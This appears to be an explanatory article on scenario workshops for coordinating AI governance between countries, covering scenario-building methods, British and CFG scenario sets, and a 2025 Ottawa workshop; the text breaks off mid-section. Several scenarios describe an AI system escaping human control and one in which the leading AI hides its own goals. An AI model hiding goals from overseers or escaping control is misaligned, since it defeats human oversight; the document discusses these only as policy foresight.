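# Scenario workshops for coordinating AI governance between countries

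## What a scenario workshop is and why governments use it for AI

A scenario workshop is a facilitated meeting in which participants describe several possible futures, or work through the consequences of scenarios the organisers prepared. Governments now hold these workshops on artificial intelligence (AI) because officials have to make policy without knowing how capable AI will become within a few years, whether people will be able to control it, or which companies and countries will lead.

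On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies met in Ottawa for a one-day scenario workshop. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. As Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios*, the participants had received a background paper with five versions of the world in 2030. In one, AI progress had stalled. In another, two or more rivals each controlled a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far beyond human ability in most or all cognitive work. In a third, such a system had escaped human control. Breakout groups discussed the dangers and what governments could do about them. The suggestions ranged from stronger cyber defences to arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers. Everyone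 spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight unit, lent facilitators for two of the groups. Its *Foresight on AI* (2026) offers four more scenarios for officials who set AI policy or deploy AI.

### Scenarios, forecasts, plans and visions

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, used to test decisions rather than to predict. A forecast, by contrast, gives the most likely outcome or a range around it. A plan sets out what an organisation will do and in what order, and a vision describes the future it wants. For AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, "attacks will double by 2028" is a forecast, and a programme to replace old hospital software is a plan. A scenario might describe a year in which attackers gain an advantage over defenders, insurers withdraw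 and several countries disconnect their hospital networks from foreign ones. An official can then ask whether the software programme would still work.

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the UK Government Office for Science's manual for officials, explains that most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume that the system will keep operating in the same way. They become less reliable over longer periods because the system changes. Pierre Wack, who had led scenario planning at the oil company Shell, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. They work while conditions stay similar but fail at the major shifts, when planners need them most. For example, in the summer of 1981 the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

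A single scenario is of little use. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) compare it to a one-legged stool in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND. Planners therefore write several, usually three or four, that together cover a wide range of plausible futures. Each has to be consistent, so that every event follows from those before it. Some participants may think a given scenario extremely unlikely, but none should be able to prove it impossible. This standard is much easier to meet than agreement on a forecast, so people who disagree about what will happen can often still agree on a set of scenarios.

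### Deep uncertainty

Scenarios are meant for conditions of deep uncertainty, a term whose usual definition comes from Lempert and colleagues. Under deep uncertainty, the people facing a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the right model of how the system works, the probabilities of the things that drive it, and the value of the possible outcomes. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight had drawn a simpler distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where no number describes them well. Herman Kahn, the American defence analyst who began the scenario method, illustrated the difference with dice. A player with fair dice can calculate the odds, but in the extreme case Kahn describes in *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, the player does not know how many dice are in the game, or even what counts as winning.

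Some parts of the AI question look easier to calculate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete on their own about half the time. The Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), gives this length as about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. The length therefore doubled roughly every three months, and if that rate held for another two years, it would pass 2,000 hours, about a full working year. Such a projection may be a sound guide over a few months. However, the office warns that the benchmark covers one kind of task at partial reliability and does not show that models can work as independently on other kinds.

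The rate may not hold. Cass-Beggs and da Mota lay out five paths to 2030, from a stall to an explosive acceleration in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up the development of their successors. People who expect a plateau and people who expect an explosion disagree not only about the odds but also about whether present methods will hit a bottleneck and whether automated research would break through it.

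Controllability fits the definition even better. Researchers can test how reliably today's systems follow instructions, but the dispute is about systems that do not yet exist. Some researchers hope to use weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that others argue a lesser intelligence may never be able to keep control of a vastly superior one. There are no past cases from which to calculate a probability.

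The third open question is who will lead and by how much. Published model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), theft, and open access to chips and data would all keep many developers close to the front. Tight security, forced mergers or a sudden gain from automated research would leave only one or two there. Several of these factors are decisions that governments have yet to make, so a government that asks how likely each outcome is is partly asking about its own behaviour and that of its rivals. Governments also value the outcomes differently, because a country with a commanding lead would feel safer in that position than other countries would.

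More data can reduce some of the uncertainty about AI. Each new model adds evidence about the pace of progress, and some of the five paths will soon look less plausible than others. The Government Office for Science writes that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by gathering more data, but this is truer of leadership and the value of outcomes, where the missing information is about choices and preferences.

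Deep uncertainty is a particular problem when several parties have to decide together. Lempert and colleagues point out that each party has a reason to pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants, so a joint analysis can deadlock before anyone compares the options. A government that wants light regulation can call rapid AI progress improbable, and one that wants strict limits can call it near certain. In a scenario workshop, neither has to give up its estimate, because participants ask what they would do if progress were rapid and then if it were slow.

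Cass-Beggs and da Mota defend their more extreme scenarios in a similar way. They argue that even a 5% chance, within five years, of superintelligence or of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at about human level in most or all cognitive work) would oblige governments to have plans. People can accept this argument without agreeing on the true figure, as long as they agree that it is not negligible. But the same argument applies to any sufficiently terrible scenario, and it doesn't help governments decide how to divide money and attention among such scenarios.

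Lempert and colleagues have other doubts about scenarios. Any choice of three or four futures is arbitrary and leaves out many that matter. People also prefer stories about one dramatic event to stories of slow accumulation, so a group may neglect gradual problems. And a set of narratives provides no systematic way to compare policies, a problem these researchers tried to solve with computer-based "robust decision making".

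### Origins at RAND and Shell

Kahn began telling short stories about possible uses of nuclear weapons while working at RAND in the late 1940s. According to *The man who saw the future*, in the magazine strategy+business, the writer Leo Rosten suggested calling them "scenarios", a word from the film industry. In *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), Kahn described a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Critics found scenarios divorced from reality, and Kahn replied that nobody can be sure of that when the reality has not happened yet.

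The meaning of "scenario" changed when companies adopted the method. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, traces the change to Wack at Shell and Ian Wilson at General Electric, who used the word for one of several alternative future states rather than the chain of events leading to one. Kahn had attached no probabilities to scenarios. Today's AI workshops use both meanings. The groups in Ottawa considered alternative states of the world in 2030, while a crisis exercise follows events step by step.

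Wack's early attempts failed. Planners at Shell's French subsidiary took two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of France's restrictive oil rules, and combined two outcomes of each into four scenarios. The resulting strategies were obvious, conflicted with one another and helped nobody decide. Wack concluded that planners had to study the forces behind the uncertainties, above all the interests of the main actors. Shell's team studied each oil-producing country. They calculated that Iran's reserves would start to shrink after about five years, and that its government would then have reason to raise prices instead of pumping more. They also separated uncertain events from consequences already on their way, such as a flood that will arrive downstream within days of heavy rain on the upper Ganges.

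Shell's managers had prepared for an event like the 1973 oil crisis, though they did not know when it would come. This account comes largely from Wack, who had good reason to favor the method, and strategy+business adds that Shell often ignored the warnings in its own scenarios. At a thirtieth-anniversary meeting in 2002, the Shell veteran Napier Collyns complained that a method built on years of research had been reduced to workshops of three or four days. The Ottawa workshop lasted one day.

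### Exploratory scenarios and backcasting

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts studies of the future by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. Forecasters deal with what will happen. Exploratory scenarios, such as those in Ottawa, cover what can happen, whether or not anyone wants it. To work out how to reach a target, planners use backcasting, which starts from a desired future and works back to the present to find out whether that future is feasible and which steps would lead to it.

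John Robinson coined the term "backcasting" in 1982 for studies of energy policy. He calls the method "explicitly normative" because the analyst is concerned with how to reach a desirable future, not how likely it is, in a passage quoted by the consultancy The Cynefin Company. The technique has since been applied to AI policy. In June 2018 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the Brookfield Institute brought 18 emerging policy leaders together in Toronto. Using worksheets that appear in the Brookfield Institute's *AI Futures Policy Lab* (2023), the participants examined AI in 2028, did a backcasting exercise, and then turned to actions for the present.

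The choice between backcasting and exploratory scenarios matters for governments that distrust each other. Backcasting requires participants to agree on a goal first, which may be the very thing they dispute, while exploratory scenarios require them only to accept that certain futures are possible. But as Kahn had already noticed, participants can also work backwards from a future that everyone wants to avoid. Two rivals who could never agree on who should lead in AI might still start from an accident that neither could contain and look for the decisions that would have prevented it.

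### The ladder of policy coordination

People can copy an AI model's files or use the model as a service from another country. A government can forbid companies on its territory to release a dangerous system, but its citizens remain exposed if a company elsewhere releases one. Separate national rules also put pressure on the most careful companies and governments. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect that companies and governments may adopt powerful systems they know they cannot reliably control if they fear that competitors will do so first. They conclude that their recommendations will work only if countries act together, and that the worst dangers call for cooperation among all governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies.

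A country can set some AI rules alone, such as how its tax office uses a chatbot. Governments also sometimes coordinate without an agreement, by copying each other's rules. At a workshop recorded in Ivey Business School's *Telecom Workshop on AI Governance*, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argued that international rules and national sovereignty do not conflict, and saw a "Brussels effect" emerging, in which European Union law shapes rules elsewhere. But copying takes time and is least likely between rivals, the countries that matter most for the gravest risks.

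Policy coordination here means any degree of fit between countries' AI rules. It is useful to picture it as a ladder.

| Rung | What the governments do |
|---|---|
| Shared terms | Use the same definitions, for example of an AI system |
| Shared risk assessment | Accept one account of what AI systems can do and what harm could follow |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Accept the results of safety tests carried out in another country |
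| Common triggers | Agree in advance on an observable sign at which each will begin a particular action |
| Harmonised law | Write matching obligations into their own law |
| Treaty | Bind themselves to one another under international law |

Governments have already made some progress on the most basic step, agreeing on terms. The European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) write in *Steering AI's Future*. Agreeing on an assessment of risk is harder. Samson, Kalash and Zivkovic (2025) prepared *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios* for the May 2025 meeting of G7 finance ministers and central bank governors, so that several governments could consider the same set of scenarios. Governments that receive the same document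 may still not accept the same conclusions.

Agreeing on common triggers demands even more, because governments have to settle both how dangerous a system with certain abilities would be and how much danger to accept in return for its benefits. Scientists can estimate the danger, but how much of it a society will accept is a political decision, and two governments that share every estimate may still set different limits. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want scientists from many countries to define capability thresholds above which a developer would need authorisation, and citizens to have a say in how much risk is tolerable.

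The rungs are ordered roughly by how much freedom of action a government gives up, but governments need not climb them in sequence. The EU AI Act already imposes common obligations across EU member states. Canada signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in February 2025, and by Rotenberg's count more than 40 countries have endorsed it. Countries can join a treaty on general principles without taking the lower rungs of accepting each other's safety tests or agreeing on a single trigger.

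The lower of these rungs depend largely on understanding, and a scenario workshop might plausibly supply some of that through a day of frank discussion. The upper ones depend on concessions, negotiating mandates and votes in parliaments. Officials who speak under the Chatham House Rule can explore an idea freely because they are not committing their governments to it, so somebody else has to make the commitment later.

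## How the scenarios are built

Organisers usually prepare the scenarios, or at least a framework for them, before the workshop, which limits what participants can discuss. If every scenario assumes that one country stays far ahead in AI, participants can't test an agreement between equals.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) requires each scenario to be plausible, consistent, relevant to the decision at hand, and challenging to the organisation's expectations. The set should also be differentiated, meaning that its scenarios differ in structure rather than vary one base case. Relevance and challenge are harder to achieve in an international workshop because they depend on the audience. For example, a future in which American companies pull far ahead may be expected in Washington but alarming in Paris.

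### Two uncertainties, four futures

In the simplest method, a group lists the factors that could shape the topic and picks two critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the question and whose outcomes are very uncertain. The group gives each factor two opposite outcomes and draws the two factors as crossing axes. The four quadrants become the scenarios. A group that chose the pace of AI progress and cooperation between governments might get this result:

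| | Governments agree on common safety rules | Governments keep separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| **AI progress is fast** | Inspectors struggle to keep up with new systems | Countries race, and the careful ones fall behind |
| **AI progress is slow** | Common rules settle in before anyone badly needs them | Companies adapt to a patchwork of national laws |

The method is quick, and everyone can see how the four futures relate to one another. But it covers only two factors, so the table leaves out openly published model weights, job losses and whether people can control the systems. A group with ten uncertain factors could choose from 45 pairs of axes, and each pair would produce a different set of futures. If the delegations disagree about what matters most, they may end up negotiating over which axes to use.

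Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise. One axis is whether the oil producers' cartel holds together, and the other is whether the Middle East stays at peace. In one quadrant, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the united cartel responds with an embargo. In the opposite quadrant, the cartel splits, peace holds and the economy grows. The example leaves the other two quadrants unexplored because an analyst would find them less insightful. Shell's planners at the time treated one of these, a united cartel in a peaceful region, as the surprise-free projection.

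A quadrant also describes only where the world ends up, and many sequences of events can lead there. The sequence may matter a great deal to governments. Shared safety rules that follow a disaster will probably differ from rules that countries negotiated calmly beforehand, yet both belong in the same quadrant.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis is a way to handle more factors. It has five steps:

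1. Choose the factors.
2. List the possible outcomes of each factor.
3. Form every combination that contains one outcome per factor.
4. Compare the outcomes in pairs, and remove each combination containing a pair that cannot occur together.
5. Choose a few contrasting combinations from those that remain, and write a narrative for each.

The number of combinations is the product of the number of outcomes for each factor. Three factors with two outcomes each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and nine give 512. Nobody can think carefully about 512 futures, so analysts check pairs. Nine factors form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, so the group has to make 144 judgements. Checking pairs reduces the work even more when each factor has more outcomes. Six factors with five outcomes each give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of outcomes.

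Each judgement about which outcomes can coexist has a large effect. Suppose a group decides that powerful models with published weights cannot coexist with well-contained misuse. If both factors have two outcomes, this rule removes a quarter of all combinations, however many other factors there are. The rule also depends on a judgement about defences against misuse, not just on logic. One company cannot lead all others by a year while all companies are level, but published weights and contained misuse could coexist if defences were good enough, and a delegation that believes in such defences would keep the pair.

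This makes the method useful for governments that disagree, if the organisers write the rules down. Two delegations can then find the specific pair they disagree about instead of arguing about whole scenarios.

Like the two-axis method, morphological analysis produces end states rather than sequences of events. Abdelwahed and colleagues use the oil example to show how this can hide a mistake. A united cartel imposes an embargo and then begins to split. Each event is possible when it happens, but after the split a divided cartel is enforcing an embargo, which makes no sense. An author who turns a combination into a narrative therefore has to check the state of the world after every event.

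### The first British set

The UK Government Office for Science built its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) by combining workshops with morphological analysis. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government took part in the workshops and the reviews that followed. The team worked quickly because the scenarios had to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and it warns that it may have missed some evidence and perspectives.

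The team drew 27 uncertainties from the experts and its own research and sorted them into five groups: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. For each group, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, for example, AI systems respond to requests under human supervision and cannot improve themselves. At the high end, an early form of AGI sets its own goals and acts in the physical world.

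Five axes with two ends each gave 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every other and removed the combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help pick five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting. The finished scenarios were "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI 'Wild West'", "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" and "AI Disappoints".

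The consistency checks removed 19 of the 32 combinations, but a few judgements could have been enough to do this. Forbidding one pair removes 8 combinations, and forbidding four suitably chosen pairs leaves 13. The methodology chapter gives the totals but doesn't list the pairs that failed, so an official from another country cannot see which judgements to dispute.

GO-Science calls the two-ended axes an "unrealistically binary simplification" and says it put the complexity back when it wrote the narratives. But each end of an axis combines several conditions, so the axes leave out some important cases. At the "higher use" end, people use AI widely, businesses disclose that they use it and the public approves. A country where everyone uses AI and most people resent it fits neither end. At the high end of the cooperation axis, countries align their regulations and there is also less conflict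 in the world. This leaves no clear place for hostile powers that agree on AI rules because they are hostile, which is the case that matters most for coordination between rivals.

The vote added another kind of judgement, since a combination could pass every consistency check and still be dropped because the experts found it less interesting. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a review of 59 studies, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) quote the researcher Selin's remark that "in the end scenarios are always selective and political". The organisers of a workshop for one government can accept that, but if several governments are to use the scenarios, it matters who votes.

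### The 2026 revision

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, written with the UK's AI Security Institute and technology department. The team kept the old uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth by separating job losses from the use of AI, since widespread use may either replace workers or help them. It also replaced the two-ended axes with a scale from 1 to 5, whose ends mark the limits of what the team finds plausible for 2030. Even a 1 on capability therefore means systems much better than those of 2026.

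The five new scenarios have these scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

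In Slow Burn, progress slows, a market correction hits AI companies and society absorbs most of the harm. In Open Frontier, AI systems are equally modest, but anyone can download models close to the best ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and allied countries share safety standards. AI is just as capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies dominate the market and firms replace workers on a large scale. In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at almost everything, and the leading system has acquired its own goals, which it hides while the United States and China race each other.

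Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but cooperation is at 5 in one and at 1 in the other. An official comparing them can see what depends on something other than the technology. The scores are rough, however. Slow Burn has a 3 for access in the scenario itself but a 2 in an annex on the changes since the first set.

The team also redefined the cooperation axis. A score of 5 now describes a world in which strategic competition and the military use of AI continue, but nations agree on shared standards for governing it. This solves the problem with the first set, since cooperation no longer requires rivalry to end.

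However, none of the five scenarios shows highly capable AI encouraging cooperation. In its notes on how the uncertainties affect one another, the office says that such AI could drive an arms race but could also "mobilise cooperation". Yet Take-Off, the only scenario with very rapid progress, has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. Participants in a workshop that used only this set could discuss how to avoid Take-Off, but they would have no ready-made scenario in which an agreement has to hold during rapid progress.

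### The Centre for Future Generations set

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank known as CFG, built its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It published many of its rules, so an outsider can check part of the work. The team began with 25 parameters, 22 of which appear in its account of the method. It set aside those that mainly cause other factors to change, such as a global recession or a Chinese move against Taiwan, and those that mainly result from them, such as job losses. Nine yes-or-no questions remained:

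| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
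| Scalable alignment | A known method robustly gives AI systems their developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
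| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects, for example of over $10 billion, to win a decisive advantage |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict the most advanced AI under a binding framework |

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. CFG then lists four kinds of combination that it left out:

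- There is neither automated AI research nor scalable alignment. Without automated research, CFG argues, AI systems are less likely to become capable enough for alignment to be a critical concern.
- There is an escalating rivalry but no automated AI research, because governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority without the gains from such research.
- There are powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. CFG considers this plausible but less relevant to policy.
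- There is a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, but no multilateral agreement.

These exclusions reduce the 512 combinations to 210 (512 × 5/8 × 3/4 × 7/8). The two exclusions about automated research leave five of the eight ways to answer the questions about automated research, alignment and rivalry. The exclusion for open-weight models leaves three quarters of the remaining combinations, and the one for the front-runner leaves seven eighths of those.

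CFG publishes no further exclusions. The published rules remove 302 combinations and leave 210, which the team grouped into about ten typical futures by judgement, discussing which differences would change the story and which futures policymakers most needed to see. The 302 include many combinations that CFG did not consider impossible. The exclusions for rivalry and for the front-runner rest on claims about what could happen, and on their own they would have left 336 combinations. The other two exclusions remove 126 more for lack of relevance.

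Two of the exclusions also contain errors. CFG explains that it left out open-weight models without large-scale misuse, but its notation excludes the opposite case, in which the guardrails fail. The count is the same either way. The finished set includes an ending with open-weight models and widespread cyberattacks, so the team evidently followed its explanation rather than its notation.

The other error is in the definition of a narrow US lead. The list of parameters defines it as a lead of less than a year over China, but in the exclusion CFG defines it as a lead of at least a year. The exclusion makes no sense with the longer lead, since an American company could easily be a year ahead of China and of everyone else. It does make sense with the shorter lead, as long as the front-runner is American. But an American developer that has fallen behind is also "less than a year ahead", so the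 exclusion would remove every future in which a Chinese company leads by a year and there is no agreement. A Chinese delegation would be unlikely to accept that those futures are inconsistent.

The exclusion for rivalry is also debatable because governments can start a race when they expect a technology to be decisive, before anyone has built it. In the British Open Frontier scenario, AI progress slows, but the world still divides into American and Chinese spheres with high tensions. That may fall short of the huge state projects in CFG's definition, but the two teams disagree about how far rivalry depends on capability.

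CFG invited 20 experts to comment, excluding people who worked in industry to keep the project independent of commercial interests. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after the feedback it added an ending in which several powers compete for years without war. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, with two endings each. Diplomacy partly fills the gap in the British set, because in it a major AI accident slows development and leads either to a system of licences or to an unstable pause.

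CFG developed its scenarios using nine parameters with 512 possible combinations, but its public explanation arranges them by two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or several control advanced AI. This simplification is understandable because few people can keep nine parameters in mind, but participants who see only the simple version may not realise how many other assumptions each scenario contains.

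The stories also come with numerical assumptions. CFG assumes, for instance, that the computing power used in the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off. CFG chose these rates to fit the narratives, so the resulting graphs illustrate the scenarios but are not evidence for them.

The British and CFG sets resemble each other in several ways, but this is not independent confirmation of either. CFG cites the first British set in support of its choice of method. At least two people, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, advised both CFG and the British team of 2026. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who reported on the Ottawa workshop, were also among CFG's experts. A small community is writing many of these scenarios, and governments outside it may have quite different futures in mind.

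### Leaving out the government's own policies

Both British sets are "policy off", meaning that they include no new intervention by the UK government. If a scenario already contained the regulation an official wanted to test, the official could not tell what difference the regulation made. The office accepts that this is artificial, and in the first set it described a government that does nothing before 2030 as implausible. It also left out any largely benign future, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action.

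The rule is hard to follow. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom) have established common safety standards for the most capable systems, so the UK must have agreed to them. When the UK's health department adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it redefined the cooperation axis to cover whether the UK builds or buys its AI and how much influence the UK has over international standards, both of which depend partly on British policy.

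The approach is still reasonable for a single country of the UK's size. The UK cannot decide whether the US and China cooperate, so its officials can treat cooperation as an outside condition and ask how their policies would perform in each case. In a joint workshop with American, Chinese and European officials, the participants themselves determine the score for cooperation. If the organisers give them a scenario with a score of 1, they tell the participants in advance to expect no agreement, while a score of 5 assumes the success that the workshop is supposed to explore.

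Similarly, in the oil example, Shell was uncertain whether the cartel would hold together, which was for the oil ministers to decide.

Organisers of a joint workshop could build the scenarios from factors that none of the participants control, and leave open whether governments cooperate. They might ask, for example, whether technical progress slows and whether researchers find a reliable way to control advanced systems. These two yes-or-no questions give four scenarios. If two governments then each decide whether to join an agreement, each scenario has four possible outcomes, making 16 in all. Participants could see in which scenarios each government would want to join, and whether its decision depends on what the other does.

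The separation is never complete. Progress slows in Open Frontier because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips, so even the capability score depends partly on what governments do. The three variables of the Ottawa scenarios (progress, controllability and leadership) would raise the same difficulty, especially leadership. Participants are also uncertain about each other, and an American official may sensibly prepare for a China that refuses to cooperate. Scenarios with fixed levels of cooperation are useful for that kind of national preparation, but much less suitable for finding out whether an agreement is possible.

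### Writing scenarios with AI

Language models can turn a combination of outcomes into a readable story within seconds. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries about their use of AI. Two thirds used it in their work, according to *AI in Strategic Foresight* (World Economic Forum, 2025). Of these, 63% used it to develop scenarios, or about four in ten of all respondents, and 69% used it to analyse trends. The experts came from the networks of the two organisations and the Dubai Future Foundation, so the figures may not hold for the profession as a whole.

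The users valued AI mainly because it saved time. Only 10% of the benefits they reported concerned better scenario development. Many respondents worried that AI would invent facts, show bias or repeat existing knowledge instead of imagining something new. Public employees were less confident than others, with 53% thinking they had the relevant skills, compared with 93% in the private sector. Some worked under security and confidentiality rules without clear guidance on using AI, which would be especially difficult for officials preparing talks with a rival.

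*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a workshop that combined a language model with morphological analysis. Ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Sweden considered the future of recycling. They used a table of seven themes, such as product design and energy supply, each with two or three possible outcomes, which gave 288 combinations. Two groups each chose one outcome per theme. While the managers listened to a presentation, a facilitator gave their choices to ChatGPT, which wrote the scenarios. The groups then discussed the drafts.

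The two drafts sounded rather alike, partly because the groups had made the same choice on four of the seven themes. One group had also specified that materials would be recycled as far as possible, but ChatGPT described a world of less efficient recycling. The drafts still started useful discussions, in one case because ChatGPT had presented as good news a trend that some managers had thought of as bad.

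Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that helping to create a scenario gave them a feeling of ownership and that ChatGPT had added value. The sample is tiny, and no comparison group wrote scenarios without AI. Persson and colleagues also point out that the managers still didn't see how the scenarios were written, since the model had replaced the expert who would normally write them.

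A convincing text is poor evidence of a good scenario. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026), experts could not tell scenarios written by people from those written by these older models. However, the human scenarios averaged only 148 characters, about a sentence or two, so the experts had little text to judge. None of the models distinguished properly between 2030, 2040 and 2050. Newer models may well do better at this, but an organiser should still check that a story set in 2030 leaves enough time for its events.

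Abdelwahed and colleagues avoid language models because the narratives these models write are often inconsistent. They instead use a planning program that searches for every sequence of events that an analyst's rules allow. In one test, they gave the program the relations between six countries as of 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, and since each pair may or may not be at war, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations. The program found eight narratives that met the criteria. In these narratives, five pairs of countries go to war, including all three that actually did by the start of 2026.

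This result is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the rules after those wars had begun, and knowing the outcome may have influenced their choices. In a similar test on shipping, the program's scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. One advantage of the approach is that governments that distrust each other can inspect the rules, change one they reject and run the program again.

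Language models are also weak at producing a varied set of scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares stories by ten models with stories that people wrote from the same prompts on an internet forum. The human stories were consistently less similar to one another. The leading commercial models could imitate a single human story well, but their stories as a group were less varied. The study covered fiction, and scenarios that start from different combinations of outcomes should vary more. Even so, half of the respondents in the OECD and World Economic Forum survey used off-the-shelf tools, most commonly a few products led by Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT. If several delegations draft their scenarios with the same model, they may write similar ones and mistake the model's influence for agreement among themselves.

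## Who takes part and how the day runs

Workshop organisers influence the results through the scenarios they prepare, the participants they choose and the way they run the discussion. In Ottawa, small groups discussed separate scenarios before meeting in a plenary session. Afterwards, the organisers drafted a report and asked the participants for comments.

### The Ottawa background paper

Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined their five paths for progress with two outcomes for control and three for the number of leading developers to get 30 possible scenarios. They chose five, most of them extreme, because they thought governments had neglected these.

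They left out a world with AGI in 2030 because they expected AGI to lead to superintelligence almost immediately. They also treated a plateau much like fast progress, because people in a plateau could rarely rule out a breakthrough that would end it. Both choices rest on disputed predictions. A participant who expected a long period of human-level AI had no scenario for discussing it.

The organisers then split two of the five scenarios, making seven discussions in total. They split the scenario with rival superintelligences by whether these belonged to companies or states, and the one with a single superintelligence by whether it belonged to the United States or China. Four of the discussions assumed that people could control a superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider this highly unlikely if one arrives soon, but they included the assumption because some companies and policymakers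 are counting on it.

### What the groups concluded

| Scenario for 2030 | Main concerns | Some of the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Stall:** AI is little better than today but much more widely used | Many services depend on the same AI systems; security agencies adapt too slowly | Share information between security agencies and companies; build systems that resist AI-enabled attacks |
| **Precarious Precipice:** AI is close to human level | People lose skills they have handed over to AI; nobody trusts information | License AI developers; report incidents as airlines do |
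| **Hypercompetition:** rival companies control superintelligences | Commercial pressure weakens oversight; governments seize the companies | Agree in advance on how nationalisation would work; prevent monopolies |
| **Hypercompetition:** two rival states control superintelligences | One side misjudges the other's strength and strikes first | Exchange information; verify compliance; set up dedicated diplomatic channels |
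| **Hyperpower:** the US has the only superintelligence | A rival launches a nuclear strike before the gap grows; factions fight for control | Prepare emergency plans; create new international bodies |
| **Hyperpower:** China has the only superintelligence | World war; annexation of Taiwan; global surveillance | Form coalitions to press China for safe terms of use |
| **Rogue ASI:** nobody can control superintelligence | Human extinction; events move faster than decisions | Prevent its development by international agreement; research control; keep offline backups |

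Participants in the AI Stall group concluded that the spread of existing systems would be enough to transform national security. This conclusion gives a government that expects slow progress one less reason to wait. The group on two rival states came closest to practical measures between opponents. Its members generally thought export controls were necessary but warned that governments would have to apply them carefully to avoid raising tensions.

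The Rogue ASI group thought that all countries could be motivated to avoid the destruction of humanity. Several members suggested using simpler AI systems to monitor an agreement, so that the agreement would depend less on cooperation between hostile governments. But those governments would first have to agree on which systems to use and give them access.

Several groups made some of the same proposals, including incident reporting and ways to verify agreements. This may reflect real agreement, or it may come partly from the shared reading. The published scenarios, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted from the background paper, include suggested policies. If the participants also received these suggestions, the groups did not arrive at their proposals independently.

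### One superintelligence, two countries

The published description of the Hyperpower scenario is the same whether the US or China is in control. In both versions, a small group might use the system to permanently dominate everyone else. But the two Ottawa groups had very different discussions.

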